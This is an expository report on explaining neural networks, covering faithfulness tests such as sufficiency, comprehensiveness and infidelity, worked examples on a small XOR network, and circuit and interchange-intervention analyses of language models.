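# Faithfulness, existence and uniqueness of explanations of neural networks

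## What an explanation of a neural network is, and three questions about it

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetical steps. The steps depend on numbers called weights, which no one writes by hand. Instead, a training procedure adjusts them until the outputs on example data are good. Engineers can therefore read every number in a network and still not know how it tells a cat from a dog. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out, and they produce explanations, which are accounts of why a model behaves as it does.

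Researchers do not agree on what an explanation of a neural network must contain. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers who study the internal mechanisms of networks have no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". This report covers three questions: what makes an explanation true to the model, whether every model must have a satisfactory explanation, and whether a model can have more than one.

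### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network's units are arranged in layers, and on each input every unit has a number called its activation. To compute a unit's activation, the network multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and an offset, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A layer's activations are h = σ(Wx + b), where x is the list of activations in the previous layer, W is the table of weights, b is the list of offsets and σ is the fixed function. Large language models have more complicated layers, but they also compute activations from weights and earlier activations.

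Two inputs, x1 and x2, are each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and both feed into two hidden units. Unit h1 fires, taking the value 1, if x1 + x2 is at least 0.5, which happens when at least one input is on. Unit h2 fires if x1 + x2 is at least 1.5, which happens only when both inputs are on. The output fires if h1 − h2 is at least 0.5, which happens only when h1 is on and h2 is off.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
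|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is on when exactly one input is on. Logicians call this function exclusive-or, or XOR.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. In the XOR network, for example, h1 represents the feature "at least one input is on". In large models, however, one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) therefore defines a feature as a geometric structure in a layer's activations, such as a direction, that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to that concept.

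A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that is hypothesised to produce a behaviour. Ablation removes a component's contribution by fixing its activation at zero, at its average, or at its value on another input. With h2 fixed at zero, the XOR network computes plain "or", which is wrong only when both inputs are on. The result of an ablation can depend on the replacement value. Fixing h1 at zero stops the output from ever firing, which is correct for two of the four inputs, while fixing h1 at its average of 0.75 makes the network correct for three.

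### An algorithm and a map

An explanation of a network's internal workings consists of an algorithm and a map from the network's activations to the values of the algorithm's variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls these the "what" and the "where". For the XOR network, the algorithm could compute A as "x1 or x2" and B as "x1 and x2", then answer "A and not B". The map takes the value of A from h1 and the value of B from h2. We call this the gate explanation.

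Activations in a trained network are rarely exactly 0 or 1, so the map assigns ranges of activation to each value, and it may determine one variable from several units. Méloux and colleagues also require the map to be consistent. Running the network for a step and then translating into the algorithm's terms must give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm for a step. For example, when both inputs are on, the network sets h2 to 1, which translates to B = 1, and the algorithm also computes B = 1 from the same inputs.

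An algorithm is less specific than a program that carries it out. *Mathematical Informatics* (Seiller, 2026) illustrates this with Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which repeatedly replaces the larger number with a remainder. One version finds each remainder by repeated subtraction, while another doesn't specify how to find it. Every program that implements the first version also implements the second, but not vice versa. A single program can therefore implement several algorithms, at different levels of detail. If the same is true of networks, the third question, whether there is only one explanation, seems harder than it sounds.

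An attribution is a different kind of explanation. It gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output, often drawn as a heat map over an image. For the XOR network, we could score each input by whether flipping it changes the output. Flipping either input always does, so both inputs get the highest score in all four cases. These scores are correct, but any other network that computes XOR would get the same ones, whatever its hidden units did. Barez and colleagues note that attribution methods indicate which inputs matter for a prediction, but not necessarily how the model uses them. They recommend these methods for triage and debugging, and warn that different methods can give substantially different results for the same prediction.

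### Why a printout of the weights will not do

If an explanation only had to be accurate, the network's complete specification would be enough. For the XOR network, that is nine numbers: weights of 1 and 1 into h1, 1 and 1 into h2, and 1 and −1 into the output, with thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5. This list is completely accurate because it defines the network, and anyone can use it to compute every activation.

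Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that every network has an explanation of this sort for every input, because the step-by-step record of the calculation is one. The record is also a formal proof that the network gives that output on that input. They call it the "straightforward explanation" and say it is not usually a good one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also grants that the full chain of functions explains any prediction, but says it would be of no use to a human.

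The complaint matters more when a network has millions of numbers than when it has nine, because a reader can work out the gates from nine numbers in a minute. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, describe networks that recognise images or play Go. Researchers have all the weights and elementary operations of these networks, yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels they grasp how the processing works. They attribute this to a lack of compactness. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose, whereas nobody has found a comparably short recipe for judging positions in Go. They hold that compactness has so far been necessary for what they would call meaningful understanding, and leave open whether other minds could do without it.

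Compression can hardly be sufficient, though. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. On their account, an explanation answers a "why" question and compresses in a way that helps someone understand. For example, the XOR network's output is off when both inputs are on because h2 detects the pair and cancels h1.

### Schemes and single explanations

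The gate explanation is specific to one network. An interpretability scheme is a general procedure or language for producing explanations, such as describing a network as logic gates and finding a hidden unit for each. Méloux and colleagues divide schemes for explaining a network's internal workings into two strategies. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. The second is to start with a candidate algorithm and search the activations for places where the network might be carrying it out.

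Schemes also differ in what they describe. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, list single neurons, learned features, circuits and the geometry of whole populations of units, and urge researchers to treat the choice among these as a hypothesis to test. The choice determines what a scheme can express. For example, one explanation of the XOR network is that it counts the inputs that are on and fires if the count is one. The count equals h1 + h2, but a scheme that allows only one unit per variable cannot represent it, because neither unit alone distinguishes all three possible counts. So a model that one scheme fails to explain may still have a good explanation in another.

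### The set of explanations that pass

All three questions can be stated in terms of one set. For a model M and a set of tests T, let V(M, T) be the set of valid explanations, meaning the explanations of M that pass every test in T.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the way the model produces its output, and the question about it is which tests belong in T. Existence is the claim that V(M, T) has at least one member, either for a single model or, much more ambitiously, for every model. Uniqueness is the claim that V(M, T) has exactly one member, ignoring trivial relabellings such as exchanging the names A and B or writing 0 for "on". Statisticians use the term identifiability when evidence and assumptions determine a single answer, and Méloux and colleagues apply it to explanations.

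Whether an explanation is valid depends on T, which researchers define differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as a valid mechanistic one if it concerns the network itself rather than the software around it, refers to real entities, gives an unbroken causal chain, and makes claims that evidence could refute. Méloux and colleagues use scores, such as the share of inputs on which a circuit and the full model agree.

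Adding a test can only shrink the set. If T′ contains every test in T and some more, then V(M, T′) lies inside V(M, T), because an explanation that passes everything in T′ has passed everything in T along the way. Tightening a test, say by lowering the error it tolerates, has the same effect. Here are four candidate explanations of the XOR network and four tests:

| Candidate | Right on all four inputs | Intermediate values readable from h1 and h2 | One hidden unit per intermediate value | A single "and" or "or" gate |
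|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates: A at h1, B at h2, answer "A and not B" | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Counting: fire if h1 + h2 is one | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Cases: "x1 without x2", or "x2 without x1" | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Plain "or", read off h1 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Candidates left, applying the tests from left to right | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The cases explanation describes XOR correctly but is wrong about this network. It requires a variable that is on for "x1 without x2" and off for "x2 without x1", but the hidden units are in the same state for both (h1 on, h2 off).

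No candidates remain in the last column, and adding others would not help. An "and" gate on two inputs, with or without negations, outputs 1 for one of the four input pairs, and an "or" gate outputs 1 for three. XOR outputs 1 for two, so no explanation can be both a single gate and correct on every input.

Only one of the four candidates passed the third test, but that doesn't make it the unique explanation, because other candidates are possible. For example, we can change the last step of the gate explanation from "A and not B" to "A and B differ". The new version passes the same three tests because B is never on without A. Only an intervention that forces h2 on and h1 off would distinguish the two versions. In a trained XOR network not much bigger than this one, Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of explanations that passed at least one of the usual tests.

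Stricter tests therefore make uniqueness more likely but existence less likely. Adding tests may never leave exactly one explanation, because the last two may both fail the next test. Extra tests are guaranteed only to shrink the set of valid explanations if each test judges explanations individually. A rule such as "take the shortest valid explanation" compares them, so an extra test that rules out the shortest can lead the rule to select an explanation it had not selected before.

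### What else people want from an explanation

People also want explanations to be brief, intelligible, general and useful, though each of these goals can conflict with faithfulness. Any of them can serve as a further test, like the limit of one gate, or as a way to rank the explanations that pass.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three measures of brevity: the number of entities an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These may rank the same explanations differently. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) weighs brevity against accuracy. For a network computing f, a candidate T and a region A of possible inputs, L(T, f, A) measures how badly T approximates f on A, and Ω(T) measures how complicated T is, for instance by its number of rules. An explanation is a candidate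 that scores low on both. On the XOR network, plain "or" uses one gate and is wrong on a quarter of the inputs, while the gate explanation uses three gates and is never wrong. If A excludes the case where both inputs are on, plain "or" is as accurate on A as the gate explanation and shorter, but it is less general because it still fails on the excluded case.

Something similar happens with heat maps that score each pixel by its gradient, which is how fast the output changes as that pixel changes. The raw maps are noisy and hard to read, so researchers smooth them. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) points out that the smoothed map reflects a simpler stand-in for the network, so it is somewhat less faithful to the original.

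Intelligibility depends on the reader. If a network relies on concepts that people lack, an account in familiar terms will leave out part of the computation. An explanation's plausibility is how convincing people find it, whether or not it is faithful. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often demonstrate how understandable their results are but pay less attention to whether the results match the model's mechanism, which rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* warns that an unfaithful explanation may lead users to trust an unreliable model or distrust a sound one.

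How detailed an explanation should be depends on its use. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Chen, Subhash and colleagues compare two users. A loan applicant needs a short list of changes that would alter the decision, while someone vetting a risk predictor for a hospital or a court may be willing to spend hours on a more complete explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same point about precision, noting that a rough picture of the mechanism may be enough to steer a model but not to guarantee what it will do.

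## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often confuse an explanation's faithfulness to the model with its plausibility to people. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of that prediction. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would weigh reasoning that the model never used.

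### Plausible but unfaithful, and the reverse

Plausible but unfaithful explanations are easy to produce. For example, a developer can train a second program to explain a model, using examples of human explanations. The program learns what a good explanation sounds like, but nothing ties its text to the model's computation. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar worry about language models that explain their own answers, because they learn from people's ideas of a good explanation, and people can't see how the models work.

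*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more positive result, that such self-explanations help predict what a model will do. The study gave the explanations to five other models and asked them to predict the first model's answer to an altered input. This is evidence that the explanations carry information about the model's behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about its computation, since the cases explanation of the XOR network also predicts every output correctly and is still wrong about the hidden units.

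An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses models with two parts, a selector that highlights some words of a text and a predictor that sees only those words. Researchers usually call the highlight faithful because the predictor has no other input. But the selector could make the decision itself and signal it by position, highlighting the start of the text for "positive" and the end for "negative". The highlight would still be exactly what the predictor used, but it would look random to a reader.

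Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the positions of the highlighted words reveal a real model's decision. They trained a separate classifier to guess the decision from the positions alone. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, the classifier scored 69% for one model and 54% for another. The positions therefore carried some information about the decision, though this doesn't prove that the predictor used it.

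People's opinions cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could judge that would already understand the model. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions cannot settle it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the maps that mark content words and would make better decisions, even though the maps never reflected what the model relied on.

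### What the tests assume

Researchers have therefore looked for tests that don't depend on human judgement. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the existing tests rest on three assumptions, which they describe but don't endorse.

One assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful. The XOR function is a counterexample. A second network can compute it with one hidden unit that fires if x1 − x2 is at least 0.5, another that fires if x2 − x1 is at least 0.5, and an output that fires if either hidden unit does. The cases explanation is correct for this network, while the gate explanation is correct for the original one. A method that gave each network its correct explanation would therefore be wrongly judged unfaithful.

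Another assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers use it to argue that a small change to the input should not change the explanation much. However, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh et al., 2019) notes that an explanation that is the same for every input gets the best possible stability score but explains nothing.

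The remaining assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Tests that delete parts of the input rely on this assumption.

All of these tests are better at refuting faithfulness than at establishing it, because one counterexample is enough to refute it. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail if faithfulness has to be perfect, because an explanation approximates the model and loses information, so the two will diverge on some inputs. (This argument doesn't apply to the complete record of the calculation, which leaves nothing out.) Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough when the model's task is judging the sentiment of film reviews but not when it is answering questions, or faithful for some kinds of input but not others.

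### Three tests that change the input

Researchers need a scale to measure how faithful an explanation is. Let s(x) be the model's score for its chosen answer on input x, such as a probability. An explanation might select a set R of important features of x, or give each feature i an attribution φᵢ.

For selections, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures:

Sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

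Comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Lower sufficiency scores are better, because a score near zero means that the model keeps nearly all of its original confidence when given only the selected inputs. Higher comprehensiveness scores are better, because removing the inputs that mattered should reduce the model's confidence.

For attributions, Yeh and colleagues defined infidelity. Let I be a change to the input, so that the new input is x − I. The attribution predicts that the score will fall by φ·I, the sum of each φᵢ multiplied by the change in input i. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction over some distribution of changes:

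Infidelity(φ) = average over I of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

Chen and colleagues relate these formulas to different kinds of mistake. A poor sufficiency score indicates that the explanation left out something important, and a poor comprehensiveness score indicates that it included something unimportant. Infidelity measures how well the explanation approximates the model near x.

### A model with three inputs

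Suppose a model's score is s = 0.6 max(x1, x2) + 0.4 x3, where each input is 0 or 1. All three inputs are 1, so the score is 1. Removing an input means setting it to 0.

| Selected inputs | Score with only these kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score with these removed | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| x3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
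| x1 and x3 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| all three | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If an explanation may select only one input, x1 is better than x3 on sufficiency and worse on comprehensiveness, because x1 and x2 are substitutes. Either one alone adds 0.6 to the score, so keeping x1 preserves much of the score, but removing it changes nothing while x2 is on. Deletion tests rely on the assumption that inputs contribute independently, which is false here.

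The conflict remains if we allow two inputs. If we require a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of at least 0.6, no pair meets both requirements. The pairs x1 with x3 and x2 with x3 meet only the first, and x1 with x2 meets only the second. Selecting all three inputs gets a perfect score on both tests, but it has the same fault as a printout of the weights.

Infidelity can rank the same two attributions in opposite orders, depending on which changes to the input we average over. For example, suppose a model's score falls by 0, 0 and 0.4 when we remove each of its three inputs alone, and by 1 when we remove all three together. If we average over the single removals, the attribution (0, 0, 0.4) has an infidelity of 0 and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) has an infidelity of 0.06. If the only change is to remove all three inputs, the first has an infidelity of 0.36 and the second has an infidelity of 0,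 because its values sum to 1.

Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods each minimise infidelity for some choice of changes to the input. Tiny changes to single inputs give the gradient, removing single inputs gives the drop in score from each removal, and a particular weighting of groups of inputs gives Shapley values, which a later section covers. So a low infidelity score may mainly show that the method and the test use the same changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly points out that some methods guarantee by construction that their attributions add up to the total change in score, so they pass a test of this trivially.

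The tests also conflict in real models. DeYoung and colleagues compared ways of scoring words on seven text datasets. One used gradients, and another used attention weights, which control how much each word's representation contributes to a later step in the network. On film reviews, gradients did better on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129), and attention did better on sufficiency (0.097 against 0.112, where lower is better). The two tests ranked these methods in opposite orders on five of the seven datasets.

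However, one method, LIME, was best on both tests on six of the datasets. It fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. On the film reviews, attention was more plausible than LIME, because it agreed best with the words that people had marked as evidence (0.417 against LIME's 0.280), but LIME had the better comprehensiveness, at 0.187. Researchers still compare methods with these two tests. For example, *CID* (2025) uses them to argue for its own measure of importance.

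### One requirement with choices left open

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proposes a reason why the tests disagree. It first proves that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all conflict with one another. In a model with four inputs, each test ranks a different one of three attributions first.

They then describe a test as three choices. A distribution ν determines which altered inputs to compare with x. A rule ℓ assesses the model's response in each comparison ω. An aggregation rule A combines the assessments into one number. They call the result the faithfulness functional. For an explanation e, it is

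Faith(e) = A over ω drawn from ν of ℓ(ω; s)

where higher values mean greater faithfulness. The assessment may use the model only through its scores on the original input and the altered one. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published tests in this form, and each rewritten test ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Four of them are:

| Test | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
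|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | a random change to the input | minus the squared error of the predicted drop in score | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | a random group of inputs removed | the drop in score, paired with the group's total attribution | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | the selected inputs removed | the drop in score | average of one value |
| Sufficiency | all other inputs removed | minus the drop in score | average of one value |

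The other four vary how many inputs they alter or restore, or count a change in score in either direction.

From this they argue that faithfulness is a single relation between an explanation and a model, but that it is incompletely specified. All eight tests check whether a claim about the model agrees with the model's scores. The tests differ in what the claim is, which altered inputs it covers and how strictly it must hold.

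A second argument, which doesn't depend on the table, is that an explanation can only be accurate if it makes a definite claim, and a highlight or a list of attributions doesn't make one by itself. Jacovi and Goldberg had called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" for a similar reason. They note that a reader might take a highlight to mean, for example, that the marked words were enough for the decision, that they include everything that informed it, or that the model chose them afterwards as support. In the three-input model, someone who highlights x1 could mean that x1 is enough to contribute 0.6, which is true, or that the score depends on x1 being on, which is false.

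The two papers propose different ways to fill the gap. Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations to match what readers expect of them. For highlights, they propose that a model first decide using the whole text, then select supporting words, then check that those words alone lead to the same decision. Shanklin and colleagues would look at the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

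### Credit-denial notices

The case study is the notice a US lender must send when it refuses credit. The notice must give the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, so faithfulness is close to a legal requirement here.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. Their method uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among factors such as credit history, then reports the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this method ranks possible notices in the same order as a variant of faithfulness correlation, which lets them examine the choices one by one.

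A refusal notice explains why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving them, and it should help the applicant see where they fell short. Both are reasons to compare the applicant with a reference profile that only just qualifies. The bank's procedure allows this, but its example uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every measure.

It is less clear how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and enquiries. But if the credit-use figure were wrong, correcting it alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor, and the notice would give the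 applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also has a problem. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. The same is true of x1 and x2 in the three-input model. Shanklin and colleagues do not settle how to treat joint effects. Context can therefore narrow the choice of test, but even detailed legal rules did not narrow it to one.

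### Several concepts, or one concept badly measured

Another way to read the disagreement is that "faithfulness" names several concepts. Chen and colleagues complain that papers use the term for different quantities, and they treat omissions, false inclusions and approximation errors separately. Shanklin and colleagues reply that rival concepts would differ in which facts about the model count as evidence, whereas the eight tests all rely on the same kind of fact.

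That reply is weaker than it looks, because the agreement partly results from how they chose the tests. Their framework allows only tests that compare scores on different inputs, but many researchers also want an explanation to agree with the network's internal steps (discussed in the next section). The gate and cases explanations of XOR give the same output for every input, so comparing their predictions with the model's scores cannot distinguish them, yet only one correctly describes the original network. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and selections, where their reading fits the evidence well. But explanations of internal workings seem to have at least two standards of accuracy.

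On the other reading, faithfulness is one definite quantity that the tests measure imperfectly, so their results should converge as measurement improves. The three-input model is evidence against this as a complete account, because sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict there even though we know the model's formula and every number in the table is exact. Shanklin and colleagues also cite work by Tomsett and colleagues, who applied reliability tests from psychometrics to measures of image heat maps and found that the measures did not capture the same notion of fidelity. Measurement error could still explain some of the disagreement in real networks, and deleting inputs is an obvious source of that error.

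### Inputs unlike the training data

A model trained on ordinary sentences may behave oddly when a test deletes half the words. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simple example in which a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a test removes a word by replacing it with a blank marker. The marker never appeared in training for this task, so the model's score for it depends largely on the random starting weights and other training settings. Yet that score is used in the explanation of every word.

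An earlier objection to deletion tests was that the model's score might fall either because the model lost information or because the input was unfamiliar, and the test can't show which. Hase and colleagues reject this objection for a single trained model, because replacing the words clearly caused the change in score. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and a score that depends on random starting weights doesn't do that.

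One proposal is to train the model on altered inputs as well, by adding a copy of each text with between 50% and 95% of its words removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

The special training also changed the scores of explanations considerably. Hase and colleagues searched for good selections of words by trying random ones and keeping the best. With the specially trained models, comprehensiveness was worse on every dataset, by up to 24 points. Sufficiency was worse by 17 points on one dataset and changed little on the others. They think high scores are easier to find when the inputs are unfamiliar to the model, because some odd combination of words will push its confidence to an extreme. A good score on an ordinary model may therefore depend heavily on behaviour that has little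 to do with how the model reads normal text.

Other remedies change what replaces the deleted inputs and leave the model unchanged. For images, Yeh and colleagues remove square patches, because most of the information in a single missing pixel can be recovered from the pixels around it. *Smaller is Better* (2025), on AI systems in vehicles, uses a test called ROAD, which fills gaps with estimated values and some noise so that the altered input stays closer to the training data. For text, Hase and colleagues found that when the same words were removed, replacing their numerical representations with zeros could reduce accuracy by 10 points more than using a blank marker.

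Training on incomplete inputs had a larger effect than choosing a better replacement, but it produces a different model, and an explanation that is faithful to the new model may not be faithful to the old one. Madsen and colleagues suggest training models this way from the start, so that people can test explanations of the same model they use. A developer can do this, but an auditor who receives a finished model can only choose how to remove inputs and check whether a different choice changes the ranking of explanations.

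## Testing whether an explanation matches the internal computation

The cases explanation of the XOR network gets every output right but is wrong about the hidden units. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's too. More precisely, let xᵢ be the model's activations at layer i, and let sᵢ be the activations the explanation gives for that layer. The explanation is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs D to the extent that sᵢ is close to xᵢ at every layer for those inputs.

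This definition compares activations with activations, but an algorithm made of logic gates has truth values, not activations. Researchers therefore need a map between the two and a way to check that the match is real. Their tests range from comparing outputs to intervening on the network's internal values.

### Two algorithms with the same outputs

The gate explanation computes A as "x1 or x2" and B as "x1 and x2", then answers "A and not B". The cases explanation computes P as "x1 without x2" and Q as "x2 without x1", then answers "P or Q".

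| Input | A | B | A and not B | P | Q | P or Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two answer columns are identical and already cover all four possible inputs, so more data would not distinguish the explanations. Larger examples can have the same problem. Two methods of sorting a list return the same result however long the list is.

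### Circuits that reproduce the behaviour

The least demanding test of a circuit is its error. Let g be the function that the full model computes, and let S be the function that the circuit computes once everything outside it has been removed. Méloux and colleagues use this definition:

Circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs x for which S(x) = g(x))

If we remove h2 from the XOR network, the remaining circuit has an error of 1/4. An error of zero means that a circuit can do the task alone. It doesn't show that the full model relies only on that circuit, or what the parts compute.

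Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed stricter criteria in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of GPT-2 small, an early language model. In a typical example of their task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the text stops just before the recipient's name. The model should answer "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56.

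"Interpretability in the Wild" proposes an explanation of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". It identifies a circuit of 26 attention heads, which are components that move information between words. According to this explanation, some heads detect the repeated name, others direct attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

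Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C is left intact, and let M be the full model. C∖K means C with the set of heads K removed. The three criteria are:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in C.
- Minimality: for every head v in C, there is some K for which removing v from C∖K changes F a lot.

Here "faithfulness" means only that the circuit performs about as well as the model, which is a form of behavioural faithfulness.

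Wang and colleagues explain the need for completeness with a model that contains two identical circuits and answers if either one is active. Either circuit alone is a faithful explanation. But if we remove that circuit's parts from both the explanation and the model, the explanation has nothing left, while the model still works. GPT-2 small has similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed all its name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads did the copying instead.

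The 26-head circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, which means it achieved 87% of the model's performance. A smaller circuit without the backup heads had a gap of only 0.1, so it would rank higher on faithfulness alone even though it is missing known parts.

Completeness is hard to check because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps, but a search for the worst subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was far from complete. It did better on minimality, although some heads changed the logit difference by only about 1%.

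All three criteria compare outputs, although they do so after damaging the network. Wang and colleagues needed other evidence for their claims about what each head does. For example, if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. When they added a sentence that repeated the other name, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence with the already repeated name had no such effect (0.4%). They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

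### The choice of replacement value

The results of circuit tests also depend on what replaces the outputs of the removed parts. Wang and colleagues found that replacing them with zero gave noisy results. They suggest that later parts of a network may rely on a component's average output as a constant, so setting the output to zero removes that constant along with the information the component carries about the input. They instead used average outputs over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The original sentences all repeat a name, so averages over them would have preserved the information that a name was repeated.

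Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a case in which two replacements lead to opposite conclusions. In Study 1, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected 12 units by the measured or estimated effect of setting them to zero, and recorded the margin between the model's scores for the right and wrong options.

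Setting all 12 units to zero cut the margin by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random units had almost no effect. On ten new questions, setting the original 12 units to zero cut the margin by 24%. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that the units store facts about capitals.

But when Yavuz replaced the activations of the same 12 units with their values from other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1% or less. These activations hardly vary between questions, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53.

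Both measurements are correct. The network's answer depends on a roughly constant contribution from these units, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about the particular question. The comparison with random units could not have revealed this, because most random units don't supply such a constant. Replacing activations with values from other inputs does reveal it, and that kind of replacement did have an effect when applied to other units in Yavuz's second study.

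### Translating the network's state

To test what the parts of a circuit compute, we have to translate activations into the algorithm's variables. Let τ be the map that does this. For a variable V, let h be the activations that represent the variables V depends on. The consistency requirement from the first section is then

τ(network's next step from h) = algorithm's next step from τ(h)

for every variable.

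The cases explanation fails this test wherever we place its variables, because inputs 01 and 10 put the hidden units in the same state but require different values of P.

Checking only the states that real inputs produce can't rule out the version of the gate explanation whose answer is "A and B differ", so we need an intervention.

### Copying a value from one run into another

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, called the base and the source. We run the network on the base, but replace the activations thought to represent one variable of the proposed algorithm with those from the network's run on the source. We also run the algorithm on the base, with that variable set to the value it takes on the source. If the explanation is right, the two outputs should agree.

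For example, suppose the base input is 00, the source input is 11, and h1 is copied from the source run into the base run. This sets h1 to 1 and leaves h2 at its base value of 0. The network then computes 1 − 0, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so it outputs 1.

The gate explanation places A at h1. A is 1 on the source and B is 0 on the base, so "A and not B" also gives 1. For the cases explanation, suppose we place P at h1 and Q at h2. P is 0 on the source, because x1 is not the only input that is on, and Q is 0 on the base, so "P or Q" gives 0 and the explanation fails.

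Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such interventions in which the outputs agree. If N is the network, A is the algorithm, and V←s means that variable V takes its value from source s, then

IIA = share of (V, b, s) for which N with V←s on base b gives the same output as A with V←s on base b

The XOR network has four bases, four sources and two variables, which makes 32 interventions. In eight of them the base and the source are the same input, so copying changes nothing.

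| Explanation | Inputs answered correctly | Agreements in all 32 interventions | Agreements in the 24 with different inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and not B" | 4 of 4 | 32 | 24 |
| "A and B differ" | 4 of 4 | 30 | 22 |
| "P or Q" | 4 of 4 | 20 | 12 |

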